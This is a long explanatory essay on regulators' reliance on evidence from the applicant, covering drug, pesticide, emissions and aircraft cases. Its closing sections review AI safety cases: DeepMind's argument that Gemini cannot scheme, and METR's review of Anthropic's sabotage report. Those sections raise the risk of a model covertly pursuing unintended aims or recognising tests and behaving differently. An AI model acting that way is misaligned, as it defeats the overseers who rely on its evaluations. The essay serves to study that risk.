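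Merck had stronger evidence by then. Slides for an internal meeting on 6 November presented a combined analysis of these trials and a third, which showed a statistically significant excess of deaths by both methods. The FDA had asked the right question, but Merck had not given it this analysis, which would have helped to answer it. The agency could also have insisted on an intention-to-treat count.

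The larger trial continued for about two more years, during which another 20 patients on Vioxx and 12 on placebo died. Psaty and Kronmal believe a safety board would have stopped it early, partly because patients on Vioxx were also developing Alzheimer's disease more often. In 2003 Merck sent the FDA the intention-to-treat data without detailed analysis or comment.

Doctors learned about the deaths even later. The articles published in 2004 and 2005 gave the numbers of deaths without a statistical test, and described the drug as generally well tolerated. The second article listed deaths during treatment separately from deaths after treatment, so readers had to add them up to see the full difference.

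Kronmal had worked as a paid expert for people suing Merck, although he and Psaty wrote the article without pay and used only public documents. Merck denied any wrongdoing, according to Our Bodies Ourselves' *More Controversy Surrounding Merck and Vioxx*. Merck's managers may sincerely have thought the excess was due to chance, but the FDA and the ethics committees also had to judge that, and they needed the April analysis to do so.

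### The Zolgensma mice

Zolgensma is a gene therapy for small children with spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The FDA approved it on 24 May 2019. Five weeks later its maker, the Novartis subsidiary AveXis, told the agency that someone had manipulated data in the application.

The data came from a test of each batch's potency. Researchers gave different batches to groups of mice with a version of the disease, which die about 15 days after birth without treatment, and compared how long each group lived. Staff wrote each mouse's date of death on a card attached to its cage and then copied it onto a data sheet. Changing the dates on the sheets could make a batch look more or less potent. The FDA's statisticians would have had to compare the sheets with the cage cards to catch this, because reanalysing the sheets alone would not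 have revealed it.

In a letter to the FDA, AveXis (2019) gave its own account of what happened next:

- On 14 March an employee told senior management that two executives had altered data or instructed others to do so.
- AveXis interviewed the employee on 26 March, told Novartis two days later, and hired an outside law firm on 3 April.
- On 3 May it put both executives on leave because they could not credibly explain the discrepancies.
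- On 8 May, having found the allegations credible, it began a formal quality investigation.
- On 28 June, 35 days after the approval, it told the FDA.

AveXis said it had kept the early investigation quiet because the two executives might have interfered with it, and that checking thousands of records took time. Its experts had found no effect on safety or quality. Novartis's chief executive denied that the pending approval had influenced the timing. AveXis later dismissed both executives, one of whom continued to deny wrongdoing. FDA inspectors found no documented reason why AveXis had not opened a formal report until 15 May, according to RAPS's *Questions pile up for Novartis*.

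In its *Statement on data accuracy issues with recently approved gene therapy*, the FDA said that the human trials still supported the product and that it should stay on the market. But the mouse test had mattered to the review. Mezher (2019), in *FDA Reviewing Data Manipulation in Application for Novartis Gene Therapy Zolgensma*, quotes a memo by Wilson Bryan, the FDA official responsible for gene therapies. Bryan called the test critical for comparing the versions of the product used in the early and later human trials. He thought the FDA would still have approved Zolgensma, but after its target date of 31 May.

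The altered dates went beyond selective disclosure because they were false data, but the company's silence was closer to selective disclosure. For at least the last 16 days before approval, AveXis considered the allegations credible and the FDA did not know about them. An applicant in that position has a reason to finish its investigation before telling the regulator, because an early warning will delay approval.

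The FDA initially warned of civil or criminal penalties, but in March 2020 it closed the case without regulatory action. Brennan (2020) suggested in *FDA Closes Zolgensma Data Manipulation Case Without Any Regulatory Action* that other companies might conclude they could also wait to report data problems. AveXis had by then promised to report any credible allegation about data in an application within five business days. If that rule had applied in 2019, the FDA would probably have known of the allegation by early April.

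### Registering trials and reporting results

The American public register of trials, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 an international group of medical journal editors announced that they would publish a trial only if it had been registered before it began. In 2005 registrations rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials in the United States and required companies to post their results, whether or not a journal published them.

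Trials of the newer antidepressants offer some evidence that registration helps get results published. The 2022 update lists a registry number for 22 of the 30 trials, and all 22 appeared in a journal in some form. Six of the eight without a number never did. But the numbers are small, and five of those six trials were of vilazodone, so most of the pattern comes from one drug. Turner and colleagues think the new rules probably played a major part in the improvement, though lawsuits and bad publicity might have achieved much of it anyway.

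The misleading article on desvenlafaxine was published even though both of its trials had registry numbers. A reader would have had to compare the article with the original plan to see that the method had changed.

Compliance has remained poor. The 2022 update cites a study of depression treatments that found proper registration and reporting had improved but were still very uncommon years after becoming mandatory. Many journals that required registration still published trials that had registered late or not at all. Companies and universities that failed to post results had incurred more than $5 billion in fines under the 2007 law, but the government had not collected them. An applicant that expects no penalty for failing to post a result has little more reason to post it than it had before the law.

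Even perfect compliance would have done little to help the FDA in the Vioxx and Zolgensma cases, because the agency already knew that the Alzheimer's trials and the mouse tests existed. It lacked one analysis of the deaths in the Alzheimer's trials and an accurate record of when the mice had died. Psaty and Kronmal recommend that every large trial have a safety board independent of the company. They also recommend trials that companies pay for but independent investigators run. Those measures would also limit sponsors' influence on how studies are designed.

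### Publishing rejection letters

When the FDA decides it can't approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. For decades the agency usually treated these letters as confidential, so investors, doctors and patients had to rely on the company's account of them.

In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA checked how reliable that version was by comparing 61 letters with the press releases that companies issued about them. The letters gave 687 reasons for refusing approval. Companies mentioned 93 of them, or 14%, in their press releases, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. They also left out 40% of the FDA's requests for a new trial, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters* (2025). Some omissions are harmless, since a short press release can't cover every minor manufacturing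 fault. Leaving out a request for a new trial is harder to defend, because the trial may delay a drug for years.

In July 2025 the FDA put more than 200 complete response letters into a public database. The release had a limited effect because all of the letters concerned drugs that the agency had later approved, and most were already public, as Eglovitch (2025) pointed out in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*. The FDA took a bigger step that September, when it released 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications. It also promised to publish new letters promptly, with the company's name but without trade secrets.

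Lurie's team could make its comparison because it had access to the letters. Outsiders can now make the same comparison, and companies know this. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warns that shareholders suing a company may cite differences between its statements and the FDA's letter. The database held 458 letters by 13 August 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA complete response letters dataset* (2026). Repeating Lurie's comparison on the recent letters would show whether companies have become more candid.

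The letters are useful to people outside the FDA, but the agency learns nothing new from them because it wrote them. They can only be as good as the evidence the FDA received, so readers would not have learned about Merck's April memo from them.

The FDA has also published the letters irregularly. In April 2026 it paused publication after a law firm, acting for an unnamed drug company, asked it to involve companies more and remove all confidential information. It released 14 more letters on 10 July, days after confirming the pause (Fierce Biotech, *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*, 2026). One lawyer argued that publishing letters about unapproved drugs violated the FDA's own regulations (Eglovitch, 2026). Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the agency, had earlier said that publishing the letters would take too many staff because the confidential parts would have to be removed.

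In *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, Liu (2026) reported on 12 November 2026 that the FDA seemed to have again stopped publishing complete response letters. Marty Makary, the commissioner who introduced the policy, had already left. In April he had asked Congress to give the FDA explicit legal authority to release the letters' contents.

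## Safety studies designed and paid for by the seller

Merck's Alzheimer's trials were large and long enough for a difference in deaths to appear, so doctors would have learned a good deal about Vioxx if Merck had published every count. Publication helps less when a study had little chance of finding the harm. Even if a company runs such a study honestly, reports it in full and submits it on time, the reviewer will learn very little about whether the product is safe.

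The sponsor of a study is the party that pays for it and has an interest in its result. For most pesticides and many drugs, the sponsor is the company hoping to sell the product, which also chooses the laboratory and decides much of the design. Unlike the judge in the prosecutor example, who knew exactly how weak the investigation was and could allow for it, a toxicology reviewer may not know how weak a study is, because the weakness can lie in a detail as small as the breed of rat.

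### How a complete report can mislead

Strains of laboratory rat differ in how strongly they react to a chemical. Earlier studies of the fungicide fenamidone had found effects on brain weight in Sprague Dawley rats, so the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked for a study of the developing brain in the same strain. Bayer submitted one in Wistar rats. The EPA asked Bayer to repeat part of the work, but Mie and Rudén (2023), in *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides*, could not establish whether it did. Bayer may have had an ordinary reason for using Wistar rats, but even an accurate study in that strain couldn't show how fenamidone affects the developing brain in Sprague Dawley rats.

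Researchers can check whether a test is sensitive enough by giving some animals a positive control, a substance already known to cause the harm. A company study of the insecticide chlorpyrifos used lead nitrate as the control. Lead damages children's brains, yet the laboratory detected no effect on the behaviour of the young rats exposed to it. In *Safety of Safety Evaluation of Pesticides*, Mie, Rudén and Grandjean (2018) counted this among several flaws that made the study less able to reveal real effects. In the raw data, they also found a change in one brain measurement at every dose of chlorpyrifos, which the laboratory's summary had not reported.

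The producer and the test laboratory defended the study in *Letter to the editor regarding “safety of safety evaluation of pesticides”*. They pointed out that regulators in the United States, Canada, Australia and the EU had all reviewed and accepted it. Their agreement is weaker evidence if the regulators all started from the same summary. In January 2020 the EU declined to renew its approval of chlorpyrifos.

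The comparison group matters just as much. A new painkiller will seem gentle on the stomach if patients in the other group take a high dose of an older drug known to upset it. In animal studies, the controls may also have absorbed some of the chemical being tested, which shrinks the difference between the groups even when every measurement is correct. Bisphenol A, for instance, can leach from polycarbonate cages and water bottles.

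A study can also end too early or measure the wrong things. Many cancers take years to appear, and a 90-day study in rats can't show them. Mie and Rudén note that standard tests for harm to the developing brain can miss significant effects because they cover only a few kinds of behaviour.

### A study too small to find the harm

Suppose a weedkiller causes a tumour in one exposed rat in 20, and unexposed rats never get it. A laboratory compares 50 exposed rats with 50 unexposed ones, the usual group size for each sex and dose in a standard cancer study. On average, two or three of the exposed rats will develop the tumour.

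The laboratory then has to ask whether chance could explain the difference. Say four exposed rats have tumours. If the weedkiller were harmless and these four rats were going to get tumours anyway, the probability that all four would happen to be in the exposed group is

(50/100) × (49/99) × (48/98) × (47/97) ≈ 0.059

By convention, a result is statistically significant only if this probability is below 0.05, so the laboratory reports no significant increase. A fifth tumour would lower the probability to 0.028. The study therefore detects the harm only if at least five exposed rats develop tumours, which happens about 10% of the time. The rest of the time, a competent laboratory truthfully reports no significant increase. With 100 rats in each group, the chance of detection would be 56%, and with 200 it would be 97%.

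If the sponsor ran the small study five times, there would be a 58% chance that none of the five would have a statistically significant result. Those five studies together would still typically contain about 11 tumours in exposed rats and none in unexposed rats, a difference that chance would almost never produce. A reviewer would have to add up the tumours across the five reports to see this.

Laboratories compensate for using small groups of animals by giving them much higher doses than people encounter, which makes most harms more common and easier to detect. This works only if a high dose causes the same harm as a low one.

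### What researchers have measured

In 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published their review as *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*.

| Outcome | Sponsored studies relative to others | 95% interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
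|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 | Very low |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Conclusion agrees with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 | – |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 other studies favoured the product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The figure for harms matters most for safety but is the least certain. It comes from only four papers, so sponsored studies might report reassuring results on harms anywhere from a third less often than other studies to nearly three times as often.

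Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, said it provided "definitive evidence" of bias, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). Her claim is stronger than the review's own ratings of its evidence, which were moderate at best.

Lundh's team also compared the studies on the usual checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to groups and whether they lost track of any, and found no difference on most of them. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. A reviewer who relies on these checks will therefore miss whatever causes the gap. The checks mostly cover whether researchers carried out the study properly, and reveal little about whether they chose a fair comparison.

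A good part of the gap in results could have an innocent explanation. By the time a company pays for a large trial, it has usually dropped its weaker candidates, so its trials should succeed more often. But this doesn't explain why results and conclusions agreed less often in sponsored studies (the last row of the table), because a better drug should improve both alike.

A more recent paper, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, covers 409 trials that all had some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Successful trials probably attract more citations, so both figures are likely to be higher than they would be for trials in general.

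Sponsors also tend to keep control of the data. *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in The Lancet. Academic authors entered the data without the sponsor or its contractor in only one trial.

Food research shows a similar pattern. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses 35 experiments on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 funded entirely by industry reported an unfavourable result, while seven of the other 19 did.

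When reviewers assess the same product, its quality can't explain why their conclusions differ. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with ten of the other 75. The link between industry ties and this conclusion remained after Barnes and Bero controlled for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status.

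BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that reviews by authors with tobacco ties were "88 times more likely" to conclude that passive smoking is not harmful. This misreads an odds ratio. Of the reviews by authors with tobacco ties, 94% reached that conclusion, compared with 13% of the others, so they were about seven times as likely to reach it. The odds were 29 to 2 in the first group and 10 to 65 in the second, and the ratio between them is 88 after adjusting for other factors.

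The tobacco industry may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger, rather than changing anyone's mind. Either way, its choice of authors would have misled readers, and three quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding.

### Bisphenol A and the case for standard tests

Manufacturers use bisphenol A to make polycarbonate plastic and the linings of food cans. It mimics the hormone oestrogen, and toxicologists have argued for decades about whether it does harm at the low doses people get from food. In *An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A*, Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes (2005) grouped the 115 low-dose animal studies published by December 2004 according to who funded them. None of the 11 industry-funded studies reported a significant effect, compared with 94 of the 104 funded by governments. Vom Saal and Hughes complained that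 many of the studies that found no effect had used a strain of rat unsuited to detecting the effects of oestrogen.

The American Plastics Council funded a report from a Harvard research centre that called the evidence for low-dose effects of bisphenol A very weak. According to vom Saal and Hughes (2006), in *Bisphenol A*, the report covered only 19 of the available studies and came out two and a half years after it was written.

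Rochelle Tyl, who had directed large industry-funded studies of bisphenol A in rats and mice, defended the standard tests in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (2009). Studies like hers follow official guidelines, which call for many animals, several doses and measurements that other laboratories have validated, and inspectors can check the records. Academic studies are often exploratory, with fewer animals, one or two doses and a new kind of measurement.

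Regulators have mostly preferred the standard tests. In 2007 and 2015, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) based its safe daily intake on Tyl's studies. *Impact of Bisphenol A and its alternatives on oocyte health* describes how, between 2009 and 2013, the FDA assessed eight low-dose studies that had all reported harm. The FDA set aside seven of them for reasons such as unclear reporting, fewer than three doses or fewer than ten replicates.

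Those are reasonable grounds for caution. Academic researchers also leave some null results unpublished, so 94 out of 104 may overstate how often low doses have an effect. But following a guideline doesn't guarantee that a study can find the effect in question, and using more animals won't help much if the strain barely responds to oestrogen. EFSA acknowledged in its 2023 *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* that a lack of studies designed to capture low-dose effects may have added to the controversy.

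In that assessment EFSA cut the safe daily intake by a factor of 20,000, and the EU has since banned bisphenol A from most materials that touch food. *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A* (Leist, Buettner and colleagues, 2024) objects that the new limit rests on a change in immune cells in mice. It notes that the raw data were unavailable and that nobody had independently confirmed the finding. Tyl's side had made much the same complaints about academic work, but these came from a commission of Germany's main public research funder. The link between funding and findings is a good reason to examine sponsored studies closely, but a regulator can't use it to determine what dose is safe.

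### Industrial Bio-Test and the laboratory rules

The inspected records that Tyl's side relies on exist because of a fraud. In the 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, near Chicago, did more than a third of American toxicology testing by some estimates. In 1976 an FDA scientist, Adrian Gross, examined its rat study of the painkiller naproxen and found serious irregularities. Investigators later learned that staff had invented data and replaced dead animals with new ones. Some rats had rotted before anyone examined them, and staff recorded these as "TBD", for "too badly decomposed". Regulators judged about 70% of the studies they audited invalid, and in 1983 a jury convicted three former executives of fraud.

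The FDA responded with rules called good laboratory practice, which took effect in 1979. Many other authorities adopted similar rules over the next few years. A laboratory must write a plan before it begins a study, put one person in charge, keep the raw data and have a separate unit check the work. Government inspectors visit laboratories to check that they follow the rules.

These rules make it much harder to fabricate animal data, but they don't require the sponsor to hand over the finished report. Mie and Rudén argue that having inspectors check every data point achieves little if the company can withhold the whole study.

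### Studies that reached only one authority

EU law requires companies to report every study they have carried out on a pesticide. Mie and Rudén checked whether 35 studies of harm to the developing brain, which companies had submitted to the US EPA, were also in the EU files on the same pesticides. Nine (26%) were missing, and Mie and Rudén found no justification for leaving out any of them.

Some of the omitted studies later affected regulators' decisions. Once regulators obtained the missing study of abamectin, an insecticide, they used it to set a lower safe intake, which will restrict uses such as spraying apples. Another study contributed to the EU's decision not to renew its approval of ethoprophos. AMVAC had applied for that renewal in 2016. Its file included seven other studies of reproduction and development that had originally belonged to Bayer, but left out Bayer's study of the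 developing brain, in which the EPA's evaluation had found effects at every dose.

AMVAC also asked EU regulators to excuse it from providing a brain study of another pesticide, fenamiphos, although Bayer had completed one in 2004. Nothing in that study turned out to affect the decision, so a company hiding bad news would have had little reason to leave it out. Some of the gaps may therefore have been due to carelessness or poor communication between the old owner and the new one.

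Mie and Rudén could not determine why any of the studies were missing. They also had no way to find studies that companies had withheld from both authorities, so the true share could be higher than 26%. The share could also differ for other kinds of study.

In six cases, the laboratory's interpretation of a study could be compared with the regulators'. Each had identified the highest dose that did no harm to the offspring. The regulators chose a lower dose than the laboratory in four cases, and in a fifth they chose the same dose but identified a more serious effect above it. They agreed with the laboratory only once. Six cases are not many, but how promising the product was can't explain the difference here either, because both sides had the same data.

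Since March 2021, the EU has required both companies and laboratories to notify the authorities of new studies, so a company can't hide a study without the laboratory's help. If an application omits a notified study without good reason, the authorities can treat the application as invalid, which delays approval.

The rule doesn't apply to older studies. When Mie and Rudén wrote, only four of the EU's 318 approved pesticide ingredients had received their first approval in the previous five years. Renewals mostly reuse existing studies, so for many years most of the evidence will predate the rule. Mie and Rudén suggest that authorities could find older studies by comparing the files companies submit with the lists of each laboratory's studies, which inspectors already see.

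Another proposal is for authorities to commission the studies and charge the companies for them. The sponsor would then no longer choose the laboratory or the study design. In 2017 the European Commission objected to publicly commissioned studies on the grounds that taxpayers should not pay for them, but under this proposal the companies would pay. However, regulators can also choose a poor design, and they would need enough expertise to manage hundreds of studies.

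### Who wrote the glyphosate review

A reviewer without time to read hundreds of studies may turn to a summary by independent experts. In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published one on Roundup, Monsanto's weedkiller, and its active ingredient, glyphosate. They concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. According to Undark (2025), a Monsanto employee had hoped the review would become "'the' reference" on the subject. It became one of the most cited papers on glyphosate.

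In 2017 a lawsuit made some of Monsanto's emails public. In one, an employee suggested that the company could save money on a new paper by doing the writing itself, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way.

The journal retracted the review in late 2025 (Retraction Watch, *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court*, 2025). Martin van den Berg, one of its editors, said the first complaint he received came from Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, who had studied the paper's influence. He also criticised the authors for relying on Monsanto's unpublished studies of cancer when other studies existed. He wrote in his retraction notice that it was unclear which parts Monsanto employees had written, and that the authors may have received undisclosed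 payment (quoted in Nestle, 2026).

Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, replied that the paper's acknowledgements thanked Monsanto scientists for their contributions. Sixty-six scientists called for the journal to reverse its decision. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that van den Berg found no scientific error. They say the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, as the paper disclosed, and that later reviewers who saw those studies reached the same conclusion. Williams's college looked into the ghostwriting claim in 2017 and found no evidence that he had broken its rules.

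The retraction doesn't show that glyphosate is dangerous. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015, while the EPA considers it unlikely to cause cancer, and neither position depends on who wrote the 2000 review. But readers give more weight to a summary by three outside scientists than to the same summary by the seller, so if Monsanto wrote much of the paper, readers trusted it more than they would have had they known.

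The later reviews may not be as independent as the 66 scientists suggest. One of them, a 2015 paper led by Helmut Greim, listed a Monsanto employee as a co-author. In June 2026 its publisher was investigating that paper and a 2013 paper by Larry Kier and David Kirkland over ghostwriting claims, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). Kirkland denied that his paper was ghostwritten, and one of Greim's co-authors defended theirs. Greim signed the call to reverse the retraction, as did the editor-in-chief of the journal that published both papers.

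Regulators sometimes know more about a study's authorship than the public does. SEJ's *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a “Ghost Writer”* (2026) summarises a Mother Jones report based on an internal EPA memo. According to the report, the EPA had known for nearly a decade that Monsanto had ghostwritten an influential 2013 paper, but it kept relying on the paper and did not tell the public. After a journal retracted a review article on Roundup's safety in 2025, the EPA said it had reviewed more than 6,000 studies and that its next assessment would not rely on the retracted article, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025).

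### A car that recognised the test

Rats in a safety study don't know who paid for it, and a weedkiller acts the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. By contrast, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and lowered emissions during them.

American regulators, not Volkswagen, set the emissions test, and they published the details so that results for different models would be comparable. The car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds, which makes the test easy to recognise. From 2009, Volkswagen's diesels in the United States carried software that monitored the steering wheel, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the official test, the software ran the emissions controls at full strength. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted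 amount of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs.

The laboratory measurements were accurate. Running the official test on more cars, or at an independent laboratory, would not have exposed the software.

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned the tests that exposed Volkswagen's emissions fraud. It expected diesels built to strict American limits to be clean on the road, and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. Engineers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars, connected it to the exhaust pipes and drove around California, taking one car as far as Seattle.

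One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, and both Volkswagens passed the standard test in the California regulator's laboratory, so steep roads or faulty equipment were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' high emissions.

Volkswagen blamed technical problems and began a recall in December 2014 to update the software. The California regulator tested updated cars and found that they still emitted too much on the road. Regulators refused to approve Volkswagen's next diesel models, and in September 2015 the company admitted what the software did. About 11 million cars worldwide had it. The company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

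The EU has since added a test on public roads to its approval process for new cars. A week after the EPA made the case public, it told manufacturers it would also test cars under other driving conditions, but didn't say which ones.

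## Safety arguments written by the party seeking approval

Even when a regulator sets the tests, someone has to argue that the results show the product is safe. In several dangerous industries, the applicant does this by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

A safety case starts with a claim. The builder's engineer claims that the bridge is safe for twenty-tonne lorries. He argues that a bridge fails only if its deck, joints or piers fail, and that none of them will fail under that weight. His evidence is the two good load tests and some calculations about the piers.

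The engineer makes several choices before the inspector starts reading. His claim covers only lorries, so it leaves out floods. He takes "safe" to mean that the bridge won't collapse, so a cracked deck doesn't count. He also decides which doubts to raise. He spends four pages on rust, because he has a good answer to it, and says nothing about the joint that slipped. The inspector could check every step, find no mistake, and still not know whether the bridge would survive a flood.

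Even an honest engineer could write a one-sided safety case because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to judge it less strictly than evidence against. The engineer knows the conclusion before he begins, has often worked on the product for years, and has an employer who needs the approval. He is therefore likely to search harder for reasons why the product is safe than for ways it could fail, and he may not notice the difference.

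### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, attributed the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

The aircraft had a safety case, which should have dealt with that hazard. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) says the manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up with the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* dates the work to 2001–2005 and puts its cost at £400,000. The Nimrod was already flying when the case was written, so a finding that it was unsafe would have been very inconvenient.

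BAE Systems identified the fire hazard around the hot pipe, which it numbered H73, but never properly assessed it. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the inquiry's criticisms of the company, which had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards, including H73, were in both groups, so the share with unfinished work was at least 40% but less than 70%.

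At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the task properly and that they could sign it off. The inquiry found that the company deliberately did not disclose how much of the work on the safety case it had left open. The ministry and QinetiQ could have asked for a list of the open hazards, but the ministry's team was poorly placed to question a case it had helped to produce.

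In November 2004, almost two years before the loss of XV230, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The inquiry said this should have been a "wake up call". It also blamed pressure to save money, a loss of technical skills, and airworthiness management having become a part-time duty. A better document might therefore not have saved XV230 unless someone had the time and knowledge to act on it. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

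Haddon-Cave attacked what he called "paper safety". Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* summarises his proposal to replace safety cases with "Risk Cases", which should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. The new name draws the author's attention to what could go wrong, which may reduce confirmation bias. A home-grown case draws on the people who know the aircraft best, but they also have the most reason to believe it is safe.

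### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

AI developers now write safety cases too. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. It argued that to do this a model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances. It presented tests suggesting that Gemini did not have enough of either.

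*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside review of this argument. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, about four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little involvement.

The reviewers first read the case separately and noted their concerns. They then broke it into claims, arguments and evidence, and looked for "defeaters", reasons why a step might not hold. They also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that DeepMind's case did not justify using the model. They deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the authors' confirmation bias. A team that works this way will find more faults than a neutral reader, so the number of faults it finds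 is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is.

Several of the faults concern definitions that only the author could supply:

- The case did not define "severe harm". Elsewhere DeepMind had described it as harm to humanity on a significant scale, and said that society should decide what counts. The reviewers had to adopt their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.
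- It covered "internal deployment" without saying whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Gmail and Android.
- It did not make clear whether "the model" included the tools, memory and safeguards that surround it in use.
- It did not explain what would make the case expire, although DeepMind was working to improve some of the very abilities whose absence the case relied on.

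DeepMind also argued that humans under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do, and that the same should apply to a model under similar oversight. It labelled the support for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertion, which they called an intuitive analogy.

They offered two counter-examples in which software caused heavy losses without anyone acting by stealth. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

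The second example falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. DeepMind could also reply that both were accidents at other companies, whereas its premise concerned deliberate sabotage at Google. But the CrowdStrike case shows that one change can pass through a company's ordinary controls and do enormous damage, so the premise needs more than a paragraph of support.

Barrett and colleagues were less critical of the tests. They thought the results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini lacked the two abilities on the tasks DeepMind had designed. But the case depended on the broader claim that Gemini lacked them in real use, which they thought the results supported only weakly.

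DeepMind may have a fair complaint about the standard the reviewers applied. They judged the document as if it had been used to decide on deployment, but they could not tell whether it had. If it was exploratory research, it would deserve gentler treatment. The reviewers acknowledged that its gaps reflected the state of the whole field, and praised DeepMind for making its argument unusually explicit, naming some of the weaknesses itself and releasing its tests for others to use.

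They also worried that criticism might discourage other developers from publishing. Critics can review a company's safety case only if the company publishes it. Developers therefore have a reason not to publish, unless customers, regulators or the public treat the lack of a published safety case as a bad sign.

### Reviewers with more access

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has seen far more of Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the risks from its models are low. For a first review, METR (2025) received drafts with and without the passages Anthropic planned to remove from the public version.

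METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concerns the risk that Claude Opus 4.6's own actions might contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read all five redacted passages and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It concluded that publishing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding, though part of one could have been published with little downside.

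The answers eased some of METR's concerns and increased others. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded seeking power, and disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of them. Staff had then checked the unscanned tasks by hand, and METR became less concerned. Anthropic also revealed that one capability test had methodological problems, and that the model had probably done less well than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that capability and slightly more worried about undetected errors in other experiments. The team that reviewed DeepMind's case had no comparable exchange.

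METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak. Its main objection was that a model might recognise a test and behave differently in it, as Volkswagen's cars did. It also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

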